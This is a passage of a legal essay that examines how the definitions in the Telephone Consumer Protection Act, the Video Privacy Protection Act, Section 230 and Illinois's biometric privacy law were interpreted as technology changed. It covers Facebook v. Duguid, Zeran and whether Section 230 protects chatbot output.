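Congress left the key word in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act undefined. It did define the key terms in two other federal statutes from the same period, but it based the definitions on the equipment of the day. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls from machines that use a random or sequential number generator. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 protects the customers of a "video tape service provider". Telemarketers later stopped needing number generators and video shops closed, so courts had to decide how much of each law still applied.

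### A definition with a comma in it

In 1991 telemarketers could buy machines that generated telephone numbers, either at random or in sequence, and dialled them. Random dialling sometimes reached emergency lines. Sequential dialling could occupy all of a business's lines at once if their numbers were consecutive. Most mobile phone customers also paid for incoming calls. Congress therefore prohibited the use of an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialler, to call emergency lines, hospital rooms, pagers or mobile phones without the consent of the person called. Calls made for emergency purposes are exempt.

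Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, an autodialler is equipment with the capacity "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called" and to dial them. Between those two requirements, after a comma, comes the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator". That phrase can attach to the verbs before it in two ways:

- It modifies both "store" and "produce". Equipment is an autodialler only if it uses a number generator for one task or the other.
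- It modifies only "produce". Equipment is an autodialler if it generates numbers, but also if it merely stores a list of numbers and dials them.

Both readings have a problem. The first is awkward because people don't normally speak of storing something with a generator. The second seems to cover every smartphone, since smartphones can store contacts and dial them.

The choice between the two readings greatly affects how much a caller can owe. Anyone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, which a court may triple if the caller broke the law knowingly. *Unplanned Obsolescence*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, points out that the Act doesn't cap the total. If a shop sent one text each to a million people on a marketing list without their consent, it would owe at least $500 million under the second reading, but nothing for using an autodialler under the first.

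### The agency changes its mind

Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write regulations implementing the ban. In 1992 the FCC said that speed dialling was outside the Act, because a speed dialler does not generate numbers randomly or in sequence. By 2003 telemarketers had largely moved to predictive diallers, which call people from a list and time the calls so that a salesperson is free when someone answers. That year the FCC decided that these machines also counted as autodiallers. It reasoned that Congress had wanted to stop machines from dialling thousands of numbers without human intervention, and that the source of the numbers mattered less.

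In a 2015 order, the FCC went further and said that a device had the "capacity" to be an autodialler if someone could add the necessary functions later, for example by installing software. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. set that interpretation aside in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018) because it would have made every smartphone an autodialler, since anyone can install an app on one. The court also found that the order contradicted itself, because some passages required a device to generate numbers and others required only that it dial from a list.

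Other courts then had to interpret the Act without a usable answer from the agency. Araceli King had won $229,500 from Time Warner Cable for 153 automated calls that the company meant for someone else. In *King v. Time Warner Cable Inc* (2018), the appeals court for New York held that "capacity" meant what a device could do at the time, without modification. It threw out the award and sent the case back for a closer examination of the company's equipment.

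The appeals courts also split evenly over the comma. In *Marks v. Crunch San Diego* (2018), a man sued a gym over three promotional texts, and the Ninth Circuit held that a system which dials from a stored list is an autodialler. Two other appeals courts agreed and three disagreed, one of them in a 2020 opinion by Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the Supreme Court later that year.

### Facebook v. Duguid

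The case that settled the question was about the texts Facebook sends users when someone logs in to their account from an unfamiliar device. Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account, started receiving these alerts in 2014, possibly because a previous owner of his phone number had signed up for them. He could not make them stop, and sued. Facebook's system sent each alert to a stored number connected to a particular account, so Duguid could win only if the words about a number generator did not apply to "store".

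All nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Facebook in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Justice Sotomayor's opinion for eight of them relies on the "series-qualifier canon", one of the presumptions about how writers use language that judges apply when they read statutes. Under this canon, a modifier at the end of a simple list of parallel nouns or verbs normally applies to everything in the list. Sotomayor imagined a teacher who tells students that they must not "complete or check" graded homework, "using online homework-help websites". Nobody would think the teacher had forbidden homework, because the words about websites apply to "complete" as well as "check". By the same logic, the statute's words about a generator apply to "store" as well as "produce".

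Duguid relied on a rival canon, the rule of the last antecedent, under which a modifier applies only to the item just before it. Sotomayor answered that the rule does not apply when the list forms a single unit, as this one does because "store" and "produce" share an object. The comma also suggested that the modifier applied to the whole phrase. Even under Duguid's rule, the modifier would not have applied to "produce", because the item just before the comma is "telephone numbers to be called".

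The majority also reasoned that Duguid's reading would have exposed ordinary phone owners to liability for speed dialling or sending automatic replies. Congress had written about the particular harms of random and sequential dialling, and the majority thought a definition limited to machines that dial that way matched those harms. It also found some evidence that a generator can "store" numbers in patents from the late 1980s, which describe devices that generated random numbers and kept them to call later.

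Justice Alito agreed with the result but objected to the majority's heavy reliance on the canon, and offered sentences that defeat it. One was "It is illegal to hunt rhinos and giraffes with necks longer than three feet." The homework example, Alito argued, works only because readers know that teachers want students to do homework. If the teacher had forbidden students to "lose or check" their homework using websites, the grammar would be the same, yet everyone would take losing it to be forbidden outright. Alito called the strength of a canon an empirical question and suggested searching large databases of English to answer it. (Researchers have since tested several canons on ordinary readers.)

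Alito's point about the homework is convincing, but common sense does not settle the autodialler clause as easily. It suggests that a generator produces numbers and does not store them, which helps Duguid, but also that Congress did not mean to regulate every phone with a contacts list, which helps Facebook. The drafters could have prevented the dispute by moving a few words. "To use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce telephone numbers" can only be read Facebook's way. Putting "store" and "produce" in separate numbered paragraphs, with the generator mentioned only in the second, would have given the clause Duguid's meaning.

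### What the ruling did to the law's reach

A company that texts people from a list now falls outside the autodialler ban, even if the list is long and the people on it don't want the messages. Some plaintiffs tried to get round the decision by citing its footnote about a machine that uses a random number generator to decide the order in which to call numbers from an existing list. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), holding that the generator must produce the telephone numbers themselves. Few telemarketers still want to do that, because a list of likely customers is more useful than random numbers.

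Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo said the decision would let companies "assault the public with a non-stop wave of unwanted calls and texts", as NDTV reported. They were only partly right, because the Act still bans most calls to mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without consent, whatever equipment places them, and the FCC's do-not-call rules still limit telemarketers' contact with people who have registered their numbers. But neither protection would have helped Duguid, who was receiving written alerts that weren't trying to sell anything.

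Whether the decision left a gap depends on how broadly one states the law's purpose. The definition is adequate if Congress wanted to keep emergency lines free and stop machines from tying up a firm's switchboard, and the machines it describes have mostly gone. It leaves a gap if Congress wanted to protect people from automated messages they had not agreed to, because it misses most of them. The Supreme Court accepted that number generators might be obsolete but said that Duguid's quarrel was with Congress.

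### From video shops to websites

The Video Privacy Protection Act also responded to a specific event. In 1987 a video shop clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 films rented by Judge Robert Bork, President Reagan's nominee to the Supreme Court. Washington City Paper published an article about them (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). Members of Congress from both parties were outraged and passed the Act the following year.

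The U.S. Code's *Wrongful disclosure of video tape rental or sale records* prohibits a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing which videos a consumer requested or obtained, unless the consumer consents or another exception applies. A court can award at least $2,500 to each person whose information the provider discloses, plus punitive damages and lawyers' fees. The statute defines a provider as anyone in the business of renting, selling or delivering "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials".

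The words "similar audio visual materials" kept the Video Privacy Protection Act applicable after video cassettes disappeared. In 2012 a federal magistrate judge in California let a suit against the streaming service Hulu go ahead, reasoning that Congress meant to protect the privacy of what people watched, whatever the format. That reading fits the harm well, since a list of the films someone has streamed reveals as much as a list of the films they have rented. Congress amended the Act in January 2013 to let companies obtain consent over the internet but left the definitions as they were.

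The same words also cover, or may cover, businesses quite unlike a video shop. Many websites contain the Meta Pixel, code that can tell Facebook which page a visitor has opened and which Facebook account the visitor uses. If the page contains a video, the website may have disclosed what an identifiable person watched. Lawyers have brought many class actions on this theory against media companies and retailers. The Retail Litigation Center, which represents large retailers, complains in RILA's *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026) of suits over routine videos that help customers shop. A website with a million eligible viewers could face a claim for $2.5 billion.

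### Who is a "consumer"?

Only a "consumer" can sue, and the Act defines a consumer as anyone who rents, buys or subscribes to "goods or services from a video tape service provider". Suppose a customer buys popcorn at a video shop, then watches a film that the shop is showing for free. If the shop tells a newspaper which film it was, can the customer sue? The customer bought goods from a video tape service provider, but the goods were not videos.

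Michael Salazar has brought that question before two appeals courts, both times as a newsletter subscriber. In one case, he had signed up for an email newsletter from the National Basketball Association and watched videos on its website. In the other, the newsletter came from 247Sports, a college sports site owned by Paramount. According to Oyez's *Salazar v. Paramount Global*, he watched videos there while logged in to Facebook, and the Pixel sent Facebook the videos' titles and addresses along with his Facebook ID.

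The Second Circuit accepted Salazar's argument, but the Sixth Circuit rejected it. The Second and Seventh Circuits hold that any goods or services from the provider are enough, while the Sixth and D.C. Circuits require audiovisual ones (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The Sixth Circuit read "goods or services" in light of the rest of the statute, which is about videos. It also noted that anyone could watch the 247Sports videos without subscribing, as Smith Anderson's *U.S. Supreme Court to Decide Major Privacy Case for Companies Hosting Video Content* reports.

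The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to resolve the split and heard argument on October 14, but had not ruled by early December. Justice Kagan called the statute's language "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer, Paul Clement, that companies could obtain consent or stop selling people's private information. Clement replied that some companies would put everything behind a paywall instead. Justice Alito asked why so many able trial judges had rejected Salazar's "very literal interpretation", and Salazar's lawyer, Joshua Hammack, said the judges were reluctant to believe Congress had meant what it wrote.

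Reporters came away with different impressions. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought Salazar would probably win, perhaps with limits on later suits. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasized several justices' worries about a flood of lawsuits.

A victory for Salazar would not settle how far the Act reaches, because "consumer" is only one of its disputed terms. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court to Decide if Newsletter Subscribers are VPPA "Consumers"* (2026) lists two other disputes: whether a given business is a video tape service provider, and whether data from a tracking tool identifies a person. The Second Circuit accepted the broadest meaning of "consumer", but it closed off most Pixel suits in *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025) by holding that the information disclosed must let an ordinary person identify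 the viewer. A Facebook ID buried in computer code usually does not meet that test.

### Why one definition shrank and the other grew

Both statutes name old technology, but only the autodialler definition makes it a requirement. To cover newer equipment, a court had to hold that the number generator requirement didn't apply to part of the definition. The video definition gives the cassette as an example and adds "or similar audio visual materials", so a court could apply it to streaming without ignoring any words. With that phrase, Congress invited judges to extend the definition, which they are usually less willing to do than to narrow one.

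The autodialler definition was unclear for thirty years, but it is clear now that the Supreme Court has interpreted it. It is also fairly easy to apply, since an engineer can say whether a system generates telephone numbers. It fits the law's purpose poorly unless one takes the narrow view of that purpose. The video definition was clear and easy to apply to a video shop, but it is unclear and hard to apply when the defendant is a newspaper or a furniture retailer.

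The video law's fit with its purpose is harder to judge. A Senate Judiciary Committee report, *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1988), describes the aim as preserving privacy in the "rental, purchase, or delivery" of videos. Telling Facebook that someone watched a clip about a football recruit is a milder intrusion than publishing Bork's rental records, and nobody in 1988 was thinking of sports newsletters. But a retailer's video about fitting a baby seat may reveal more about a viewer than a rented comedy does. Excluding every business that does not sell or rent films would leave the more revealing record unprotected.

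### Defining by function

One remedy is to define a technology by what it does rather than how it works. The phone law does this with the phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice", which describes what a person hears, whatever machine produces it. Congress therefore did not have to foresee voice cloning, and in February 2024 the FCC confirmed that the phrase covers AI-generated voices.

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in definitions of AI. The OECD, an international body, based its definition on what AI systems can do and revised it after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in 2019, instead defined an "automated decision system" without reference to any particular technology and needed no revision. This evidence is limited because Congress never enacted the bill, so no court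 has had to decide what its definition leaves out. A definition can also keep applying to new technology because it covers too much, as the video law's may have done.

Duguid asked the Court for a functional test, whether a system can dial "without human intervention". The majority refused, partly because every machine needs some human intervention, if only from the person who programs it, and judges would have to decide how much automation was too much. A drafter can reduce that problem by adding a number:

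> "Mass calling system" means a system that calls or texts more than 500 different numbers in any 24-hour period without a person choosing each number individually.

The table compares this definition with the two readings of the 1991 text. "Covered" means that the caller needs consent.

| Caller | Generator required (*Duguid*) | Stored list is enough (*Marks*) | Mass calling system |
|---|---|---|---|
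| Machine dialling thousands of random numbers a day | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Shop texting 50,000 people from a list | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Facebook's login alerts | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Smartphone sending a few automatic replies | Not covered | Covered, in the Supreme Court's view | Not covered |
| Call-centre worker choosing and dialling each number | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered |

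The new definition separates the shop from the smartphone, which neither reading of the old text could do. But a telemarketer could divide a campaign among several systems that each call 499 people, so the law would need a provision treating them as one. A random dialler that stayed below the limit could still reach an emergency line. Lawyers would argue over whether a worker who approves a screen of twenty names has chosen each one. Facebook would also owe damages whenever a security alert, which most recipients want, went to a phone number that had passed to a new owner. A fair law would probably excuse the first few messages and impose liability once the recipient had asked the sender to stop.

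For video, the equivalent would be a law covering any business that supplies videos and records who watched them. That would end most arguments about what counts as a video tape service provider and who counts as a consumer, but it would also extend the law to almost every large website. A legislature that chose this definition should lower the $2,500 minimum in damages. That amount made sense when a shop clerk disclosed one customer's rentals, but a website can now disclose what a million people watched through one line of code.

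### Letting an agency update the definition

The other remedy, which neither statute uses, is to keep a precise definition and give an agency the power to change it. The video law gives no agency the power to write rules under it. The phone law requires the FCC to implement the ban and lets it grant certain exemptions, but gives it no express power to rewrite the definition of an autodialler. So when the FCC extended the definition to new equipment, it had to present the change as an interpretation of the 1991 wording, which courts could reject as a misreading. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges hearing private suits under the Act need not follow the FCC's reading.

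Adams and colleagues conclude that legislators must now get definitions right themselves, because since *Loper Bright* they can no longer leave the task to agencies. That is too strong, since Congress can still delegate the power expressly. It could have added something like this in 1991:

> The Commission may by rule add a type of equipment to this definition, or remove one, if it finds that callers commonly use that equipment to contact large numbers of people without their consent. A change applies only to calls made at least 180 days after the Commission publishes it.

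With this power, the FCC could have added predictive diallers in 2003, and the comma would have mattered much less. Having to make a finding would also have made it hard for the FCC to add every smartphone, which its 2015 order effectively did. The 180-day delay protects companies from owing $500 for each call that was lawful when they made it.

The main drawback is that the law's scope comes to depend on who runs the agency. Ajit Pai dissented from the 2015 order as a commissioner, was chairman by the time the court set it aside, and welcomed the decision. An agency can also leave an outdated definition alone, and any change it makes exposes it to a lawsuit over whether the evidence supports its finding. People who look up the statute must also check the regulations to find out what it covers. A telemarketing firm or an AI developer watching a compute threshold can pay a lawyer to follow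 the changes, but voters are unlikely to look beyond the statute.

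## Section 230: a short immunity misread by courts and the public

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites and other online services from lawsuits over what their users post. Unlike the autodialler law, which described a particular machine, its main sentence mentions hardly any technology and is only 26 words long, so voters could easily read it. But courts have disagreed about what "publisher" means in that sentence, and prominent politicians have told the public that the law contains a condition that isn't there.

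### The decision Congress wanted to undo

American defamation law distinguishes publishers from distributors. A newspaper is a publisher and can be liable for a defamatory statement even without proof that it knew the statement was in the paper. A newsstand is a distributor and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the statement.

Early online services resembled both publishers and distributors. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, which had not reviewed the material in dispute, as a distributor. An anonymous user of a rival service, Prodigy, later accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened and edited messages and advertised that it controlled content. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by leaving offensive posts alone.

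Congress responded the following year with two provisions, which appear in the U.S. Code's *47 USCS § 230*:

- The hosting provision, (c)(1), says that a court may not treat anyone who provides or uses an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider".
- The removal provision, (c)(2), says that they are not liable for restricting, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. It also protects those who give other people the means to filter such material.

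An "information content provider" is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply. Congress did not define "publisher".

### Does "publisher" include a distributor?

On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an ad on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, and told buyers to call "Ken" at a Seattle number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. He ran a business from home, so he could not change the number. AOL promised to remove the post, but more appeared, and within days Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

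Zeran sued AOL for acting too slowly. The hosting provision plainly barred courts from holding AOL strictly liable as if it were a newspaper. But Zeran argued that AOL was a distributor that knew about the posts, and that Congress had said nothing about distributors.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected the argument. Relying on a standard treatise, Chief Judge Wilkinson wrote that defamation law treats everyone who takes part in spreading a statement as its publisher, and that even failing to remove someone else's statement can count as publication. On this reasoning, a bookseller is a publisher too, although it is liable only if it knows about the defamatory statement, so a law that protects publishers also protects booksellers.

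Wilkinson also thought Zeran's reading would defeat the law's purposes. Anyone who disliked a post could complain about it at no cost. The service would then have to investigate quickly and decide whether the post was defamatory. Because it risked a lawsuit only by leaving the post up, the service would usually remove it. A service that screened its boards would also learn about more bad posts and become liable for more of them, which was the problem with *Stratton Oakmont*.

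Other courts followed *Zeran* for decades, but Justice Thomas challenged it in 2020, in a statement accompanying the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC*. Thomas accepted that some legal sources call distributors "secondary publishers" but gave three reasons to doubt that Congress used the word that way:

- Another section of the same Act punishes people who knowingly show obscene material to children, including material that someone else created. It would be odd for Congress to abolish liability for knowing distribution in one section and impose it in another.
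- *Stratton Oakmont* had used "publisher" and "distributor" as contrasting terms, and Congress was responding to that decision.
- Congress could have written that no provider "shall be held liable" for other people's information. It used those words in the removal provision, and courts normally presume that a change of wording is deliberate.

The argument about obscene material is the weakest. Section 230 expressly does not affect criminal enforcement against such material, so Congress could have abolished distributor liability in general and kept it for that material. The other two are strong, and Thomas probably has the better case on the text alone. Wilkinson's prediction about complaints is harder to answer, because making services liable for what they discover while screening undermines a law meant to encourage screening.

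Congress has also had time to correct *Zeran* and has not done so. A House committee endorsed the decision in 2002, though that is weak evidence of what the Congress that passed Section 230 meant. When Congress has wanted services to act on complaints, it has written separate laws for particular material, as it did for copyright infringement in 1998. At a 2026 hearing, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*, Senator Ted Cruz pointed out that the TAKE IT DOWN Act created a complaint process for victims of non-consensual intimate images without amending Section 230.

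Thomas wrote alone, and the statement has no legal force. Its subject was also only loosely related to the case before the Court, as its critics complained.

### "Otherwise objectionable"

That case concerned the removal provision. Malwarebytes and Enigma sell competing security software, and Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes had reconfigured its product to block Enigma's programs in order to win customers. Malwarebytes replied that the Act protects anyone who supplies tools to filter material that a provider considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable".

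In 2019 the Ninth Circuit declined to limit "otherwise objectionable" to material like the other items on the list, because it thought those items were too varied to form a category. But it held that the phrase does not cover software that a company blocks to harm a competitor. The judges relied heavily on the Act's policy of encouraging competition.

TechFreedom's *Justice Thomas Garbles Section 230 in Unwarranted Judicial Commentary* objects that the court read a "good faith" requirement into the clause on supplying filters, when Congress had put those words only in the clause on removing material. This is a fair criticism of the court's method, even if few people would want a company to be able to disable a rival's product with impunity. Congress had used the word "considers", which left companies to decide what is objectionable, and the court took away part of that discretion.

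### Recommendations

When Section 230 became law in 1996, bulletin boards mostly displayed what users posted, but services now choose which posts each user sees. *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) gave the Supreme Court its first chance to decide whether Section 230 protects those choices. After Islamic State attackers killed an American student in Paris, her family sued Google because YouTube had recommended the group's videos. On the same day, in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Court held that a similar complaint against Twitter and other companies did not show that they had aided terrorism. The family in *Gonzalez* was therefore likely to lose whatever Section 230 meant, so the Court declined to interpret it.

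A federal appeals court in Philadelphia went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok had recommended to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She died attempting it. The Supreme Court had recently said that a platform's selection of other people's posts can be the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. The appeals court inferred that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and not information provided by another.

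The problem with this reasoning is that publishers have always chosen what to publish. A newspaper expresses something by choosing which letters to print, but readers still write the letters. If selecting a post turns it into the service's own speech, the hosting provision gives little protection to any service that ranks posts. A federal judge in California reached the opposite result in *Suddeth v. Meta* (2026), holding that Section 230 protected Facebook when its algorithms spread fraudulent investment advertisements that other people had written.

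Courts have also begun to question how early Section 230 lets a service escape a lawsuit. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit, so a service whose early Section 230 defence fails cannot appeal immediately. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to ...* (Cope, 2026) and *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (Masnick, 2026) argue that early dismissal was the law's main benefit. The statute gives this view some support, since it says that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law. But the hosting provision itself does not mention immunity, a term that judges introduced.

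### A chatbot's own words

Whether Section 230 protects an AI company depends largely on the word "another". If someone makes a fake war video elsewhere and posts it on X, another person has provided it. But X also invites users to ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a video is genuine. If Grok wrongly says yes, the company's own system has produced the false statement. Villanueva (2026) concludes in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that no court has yet stated a clear rule for that situation.

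Two older decisions suggest the company would be unprotected. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit denied protection to a flat-sharing site that required users to answer discriminatory questions, because the site had helped create what was unlawful about their profiles. The site kept its protection for an open comments box. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, the court that decided *Zeran* allowed a suit against a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly introduced errors.

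An AI company can argue that Section 230 protects it because its model rearranges other people's text and responds to a user's prompt. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* draws on *Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court found that Twitter's algorithm was passive and indifferent to content. But *Taamneh* concerned an anti-terrorism law, and Twitter's algorithm passed on posts without writing any. During argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would not be protected, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI*. Reason quotes Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, making the same point. Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, did not raise Section 230 when a family sued it over a teenager's suicide.

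The ruling closest to the question is *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), which the judge in *Suddeth* issued the same day. Both cases involved fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. The plaintiffs in *Bouck* alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text after scammers supplied the idea. The judge held that Section 230 does not protect that degree of participation. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says that on one reading Section 230 excludes anything new that a model writes, as opposed to text it copies word for word.

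*Bouck* is weak support for such a broad rule, because the judge was assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The plaintiffs also lost in June. The judge reasoned that if Meta had helped write the advertisements, the suit was really about false statements in a sale of securities, and a federal statute barred the plaintiffs from bringing it under state law. In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations of sexual assault that its Bard chatbot had allegedly produced. The judge said the early stages of the case depended on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

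The chatbot itself may not qualify as the other "information content provider", because the definition requires a "person or entity". In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit viewed an AI assistant as a tool and not a person, though that case concerned a different statute. The law professor Eugene Volokh warned that granting immunity for a chatbot's libels would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

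Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed to settle the matter with the U.S. Senate's *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), which would have removed any immunity from claims about generative AI. A witness statement to the Senate Commerce Committee supports a later bill from Senators Hawley and Durbin. The witness thought that Section 230's text already excludes a chatbot's output but feared that lower courts, following *Zeran*, would extend the immunity anyway. In December 2025, Hawley, Blumenthal and Durbin were among ten senators from both parties who introduced a bill to repeal the whole section, according to the Office of Senator Lindsey Graham's *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online* (2025). Section 230 was still in the U.S. Code in late September 2026.

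### "Platform or publisher"

In public debate, many people wrongly say that Section 230 makes a website choose between being a neutral "platform", which is immune from liability for what users post, and a "publisher", which may favour some opinions but is liable for everything it carries.

Liability under Section 230 depends on who created each piece of information. A newspaper is liable for its own articles but not for readers' comments under them, and Facebook is liable for its own announcements but not for its users' posts. It is a misreport to say that the law requires a service to be neutral or to choose a status, and the word "platform" does not appear in it. The removal provision exists so that services can take down some posts without becoming liable for the posts they leave up.

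The claim roughly describes the law just before Section 230, when *Stratton Oakmont* made a service that edited posts liable as a publisher. Congress may have encouraged the claim by praising the internet, in the Act's findings, as a forum for "a true diversity of political discourse". But that phrase explains why Congress acted and imposes no duty on anyone. Facebook added to the confusion in 2018, when its lawyers compared its decisions to a publisher's in a California court while its executives told the public that it was a technology company. Under *Zeran* the two positions are compatible, because Section 230 protects a service when it makes a publisher's decisions.

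No survey seems to have measured how many people believe the claim, but there is plenty of documentary evidence that it spread:

- At a Senate hearing in April 2018, Cruz told Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that being a "neutral public forum" was the condition for immunity.
- In 2019 Senator Hawley introduced a bill to make large companies prove their political neutrality before they could receive immunity. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the law already required neutrality.
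- In 2020 Masnick's website, Techdirt, published a standard reply for people to send to anyone who got Section 230 wrong. The platform-or-publisher claim was among the first errors it corrected.

President Trump's executive order of May 2020, since revoked, declared that a service that removes posts in bad faith should lose its protection and face liability like a traditional publisher. The order had some basis in the statute, because the removal provision requires good faith. But the hosting provision has no such condition, so a service that loses protection for one removal is still protected for everything its users post.

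The claim that Congress *ought* to make websites choose is a policy proposal, so it does not misreport the statute. Thomas's reading of "publisher" is contested, and it would not require websites to be neutral either.

### An ordinary word with a legal meaning

Section 230 stops a court from treating a website as the publisher of its users' posts, even when the website behaves like one. But most people think of a publisher as a business that brings out books or newspapers. A reader could therefore take the law to describe a type of company, and conclude that a website no longer qualifies for immunity once it starts to behave like a newspaper.

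The everyday meaning of "publishing" misleads experts too. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, mocks a court for writing about someone who "passively permits the publishing" of another person's words, arguing that publishing is never passive. That is true in ordinary English, but in defamation law, as Wilkinson explained, leaving a statement up can count as publishing it.

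A phrase like "information content provider" is ugly, but it warns readers to look for a definition. "Publisher" gives no such warning. Knowing that it was a legal term would not have settled Zeran's case either, since lawyers used it both for everyone who spreads a statement and for those who are not mere distributors. A drafter could have avoided the noun:

> A provider or user of an online service is not liable for information that someone else created, even if the provider or user knew it was unlawful, and even if they selected, recommended or removed other people's information. They remain liable for information they create, including with an automated system.

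Under this text, Zeran would still lose, TikTok would win *Anderson*, and Meta would be responsible for false claims that its tool added to an advertisement. A Congress that preferred Thomas's reading could replace "even if the provider or user knew" with "unless the provider or user knew or had reason to know". Some disputes about AI would remain. For example, if a chatbot accurately summarises a newspaper's false story, lawyers could still argue over whether the newspaper or the chatbot's maker created the summary.

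Section 230's original sentence was unclear in 1996, became fairly clear once courts adopted *Zeran*, and is becoming less clear as courts disagree about whether it covers recommendations. It was easy to apply when a judge only had to ask who had written a post. It protects online speech well, but it is a poor fit if Congress also wanted services to remove posts they knew were defamatory.

The new wording might not have prevented the misreport. It would have removed the word "publisher", but people who wanted Facebook to be neutral had political reasons to say that the law required it, and most of their audience would never have checked the text. Similar conditions helped some claims about California's SB 1047. A legislature that expects such a claim can contradict it directly, in this case by adding "This protection does not depend on political neutrality". That would at least give journalists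 a sentence to quote.

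## Illinois's biometric privacy law: who may sue, and what counts as one violation

The disputes over hacking, autodiallers and online publishing were mostly about which conduct the law covered. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 left less doubt about that. A business can learn from the Act what it must do before scanning fingerprints. But the legislature wrote the part about suing for damages much less carefully, and Illinois courts spent years working out how much a business owes if it skips those steps.

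### Duties a business can follow

The Act protects "biometric identifiers", which it defines with a short list: retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. The legislature's concern was that people can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. A private business that handles such data has five main duties:

- It must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data. It must destroy the data once they have served their purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the business if that comes sooner.
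- Before collecting the data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release.
- It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from them.
- It may not disclose the data without consent, unless another exception applies.
- It must protect the data with "the reasonable standard of care" in its industry, and at least as well as it protects its other confidential information, according to Justia's *2022 Illinois Compiled Statutes*.

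The last duty contains a standard, but the others are rules. The consent duty is clear and easy to apply, because an employer either has a signed release or doesn't. It also fits the Act's purpose, since people who know about a scan can refuse it.

Some words in the Act's duties still caused disputes, including "possession" and "collect", which the Act does not define. The Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* describes *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), in which users sued over the face and fingerprint recognition on Apple's devices. An appeals court used dictionary definitions and held that Apple neither possessed nor collected the data, because the data stayed on each user's device, where the user could delete them.

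### The clause that enforces them

Section 20 of the Act (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/20*) lets "any person aggrieved by a violation" sue. A winning plaintiff may recover "for each violation" $1,000 if the business was negligent or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or the plaintiff's actual loss if that is larger. The court may also award the plaintiff legal fees and issue an injunction against the business.

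The 2008 text did not define "aggrieved," explain how to count violations, set a deadline for suing, or limit the total a business could owe. Diver tolerates vaguer penalties because only a few officials apply them. That reason does not suit a law that private citizens enforce, since every plaintiff's lawyer and every company deciding whether to settle has to read the penalty clause. People filed nearly 2,000 suits under the Act between 2017 and early 2023, according to a Reuters count cited in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023).

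### Who is "aggrieved"?

In 2014 Alexander Rosenbach, who was 14, visited a Six Flags amusement park on a school trip and had to scan his thumb to collect a season pass his mother had bought online. Neither of them had signed a release. The family sued, but did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the thumbprint. An appeals court held that someone who alleges "only a technical violation" is not aggrieved.

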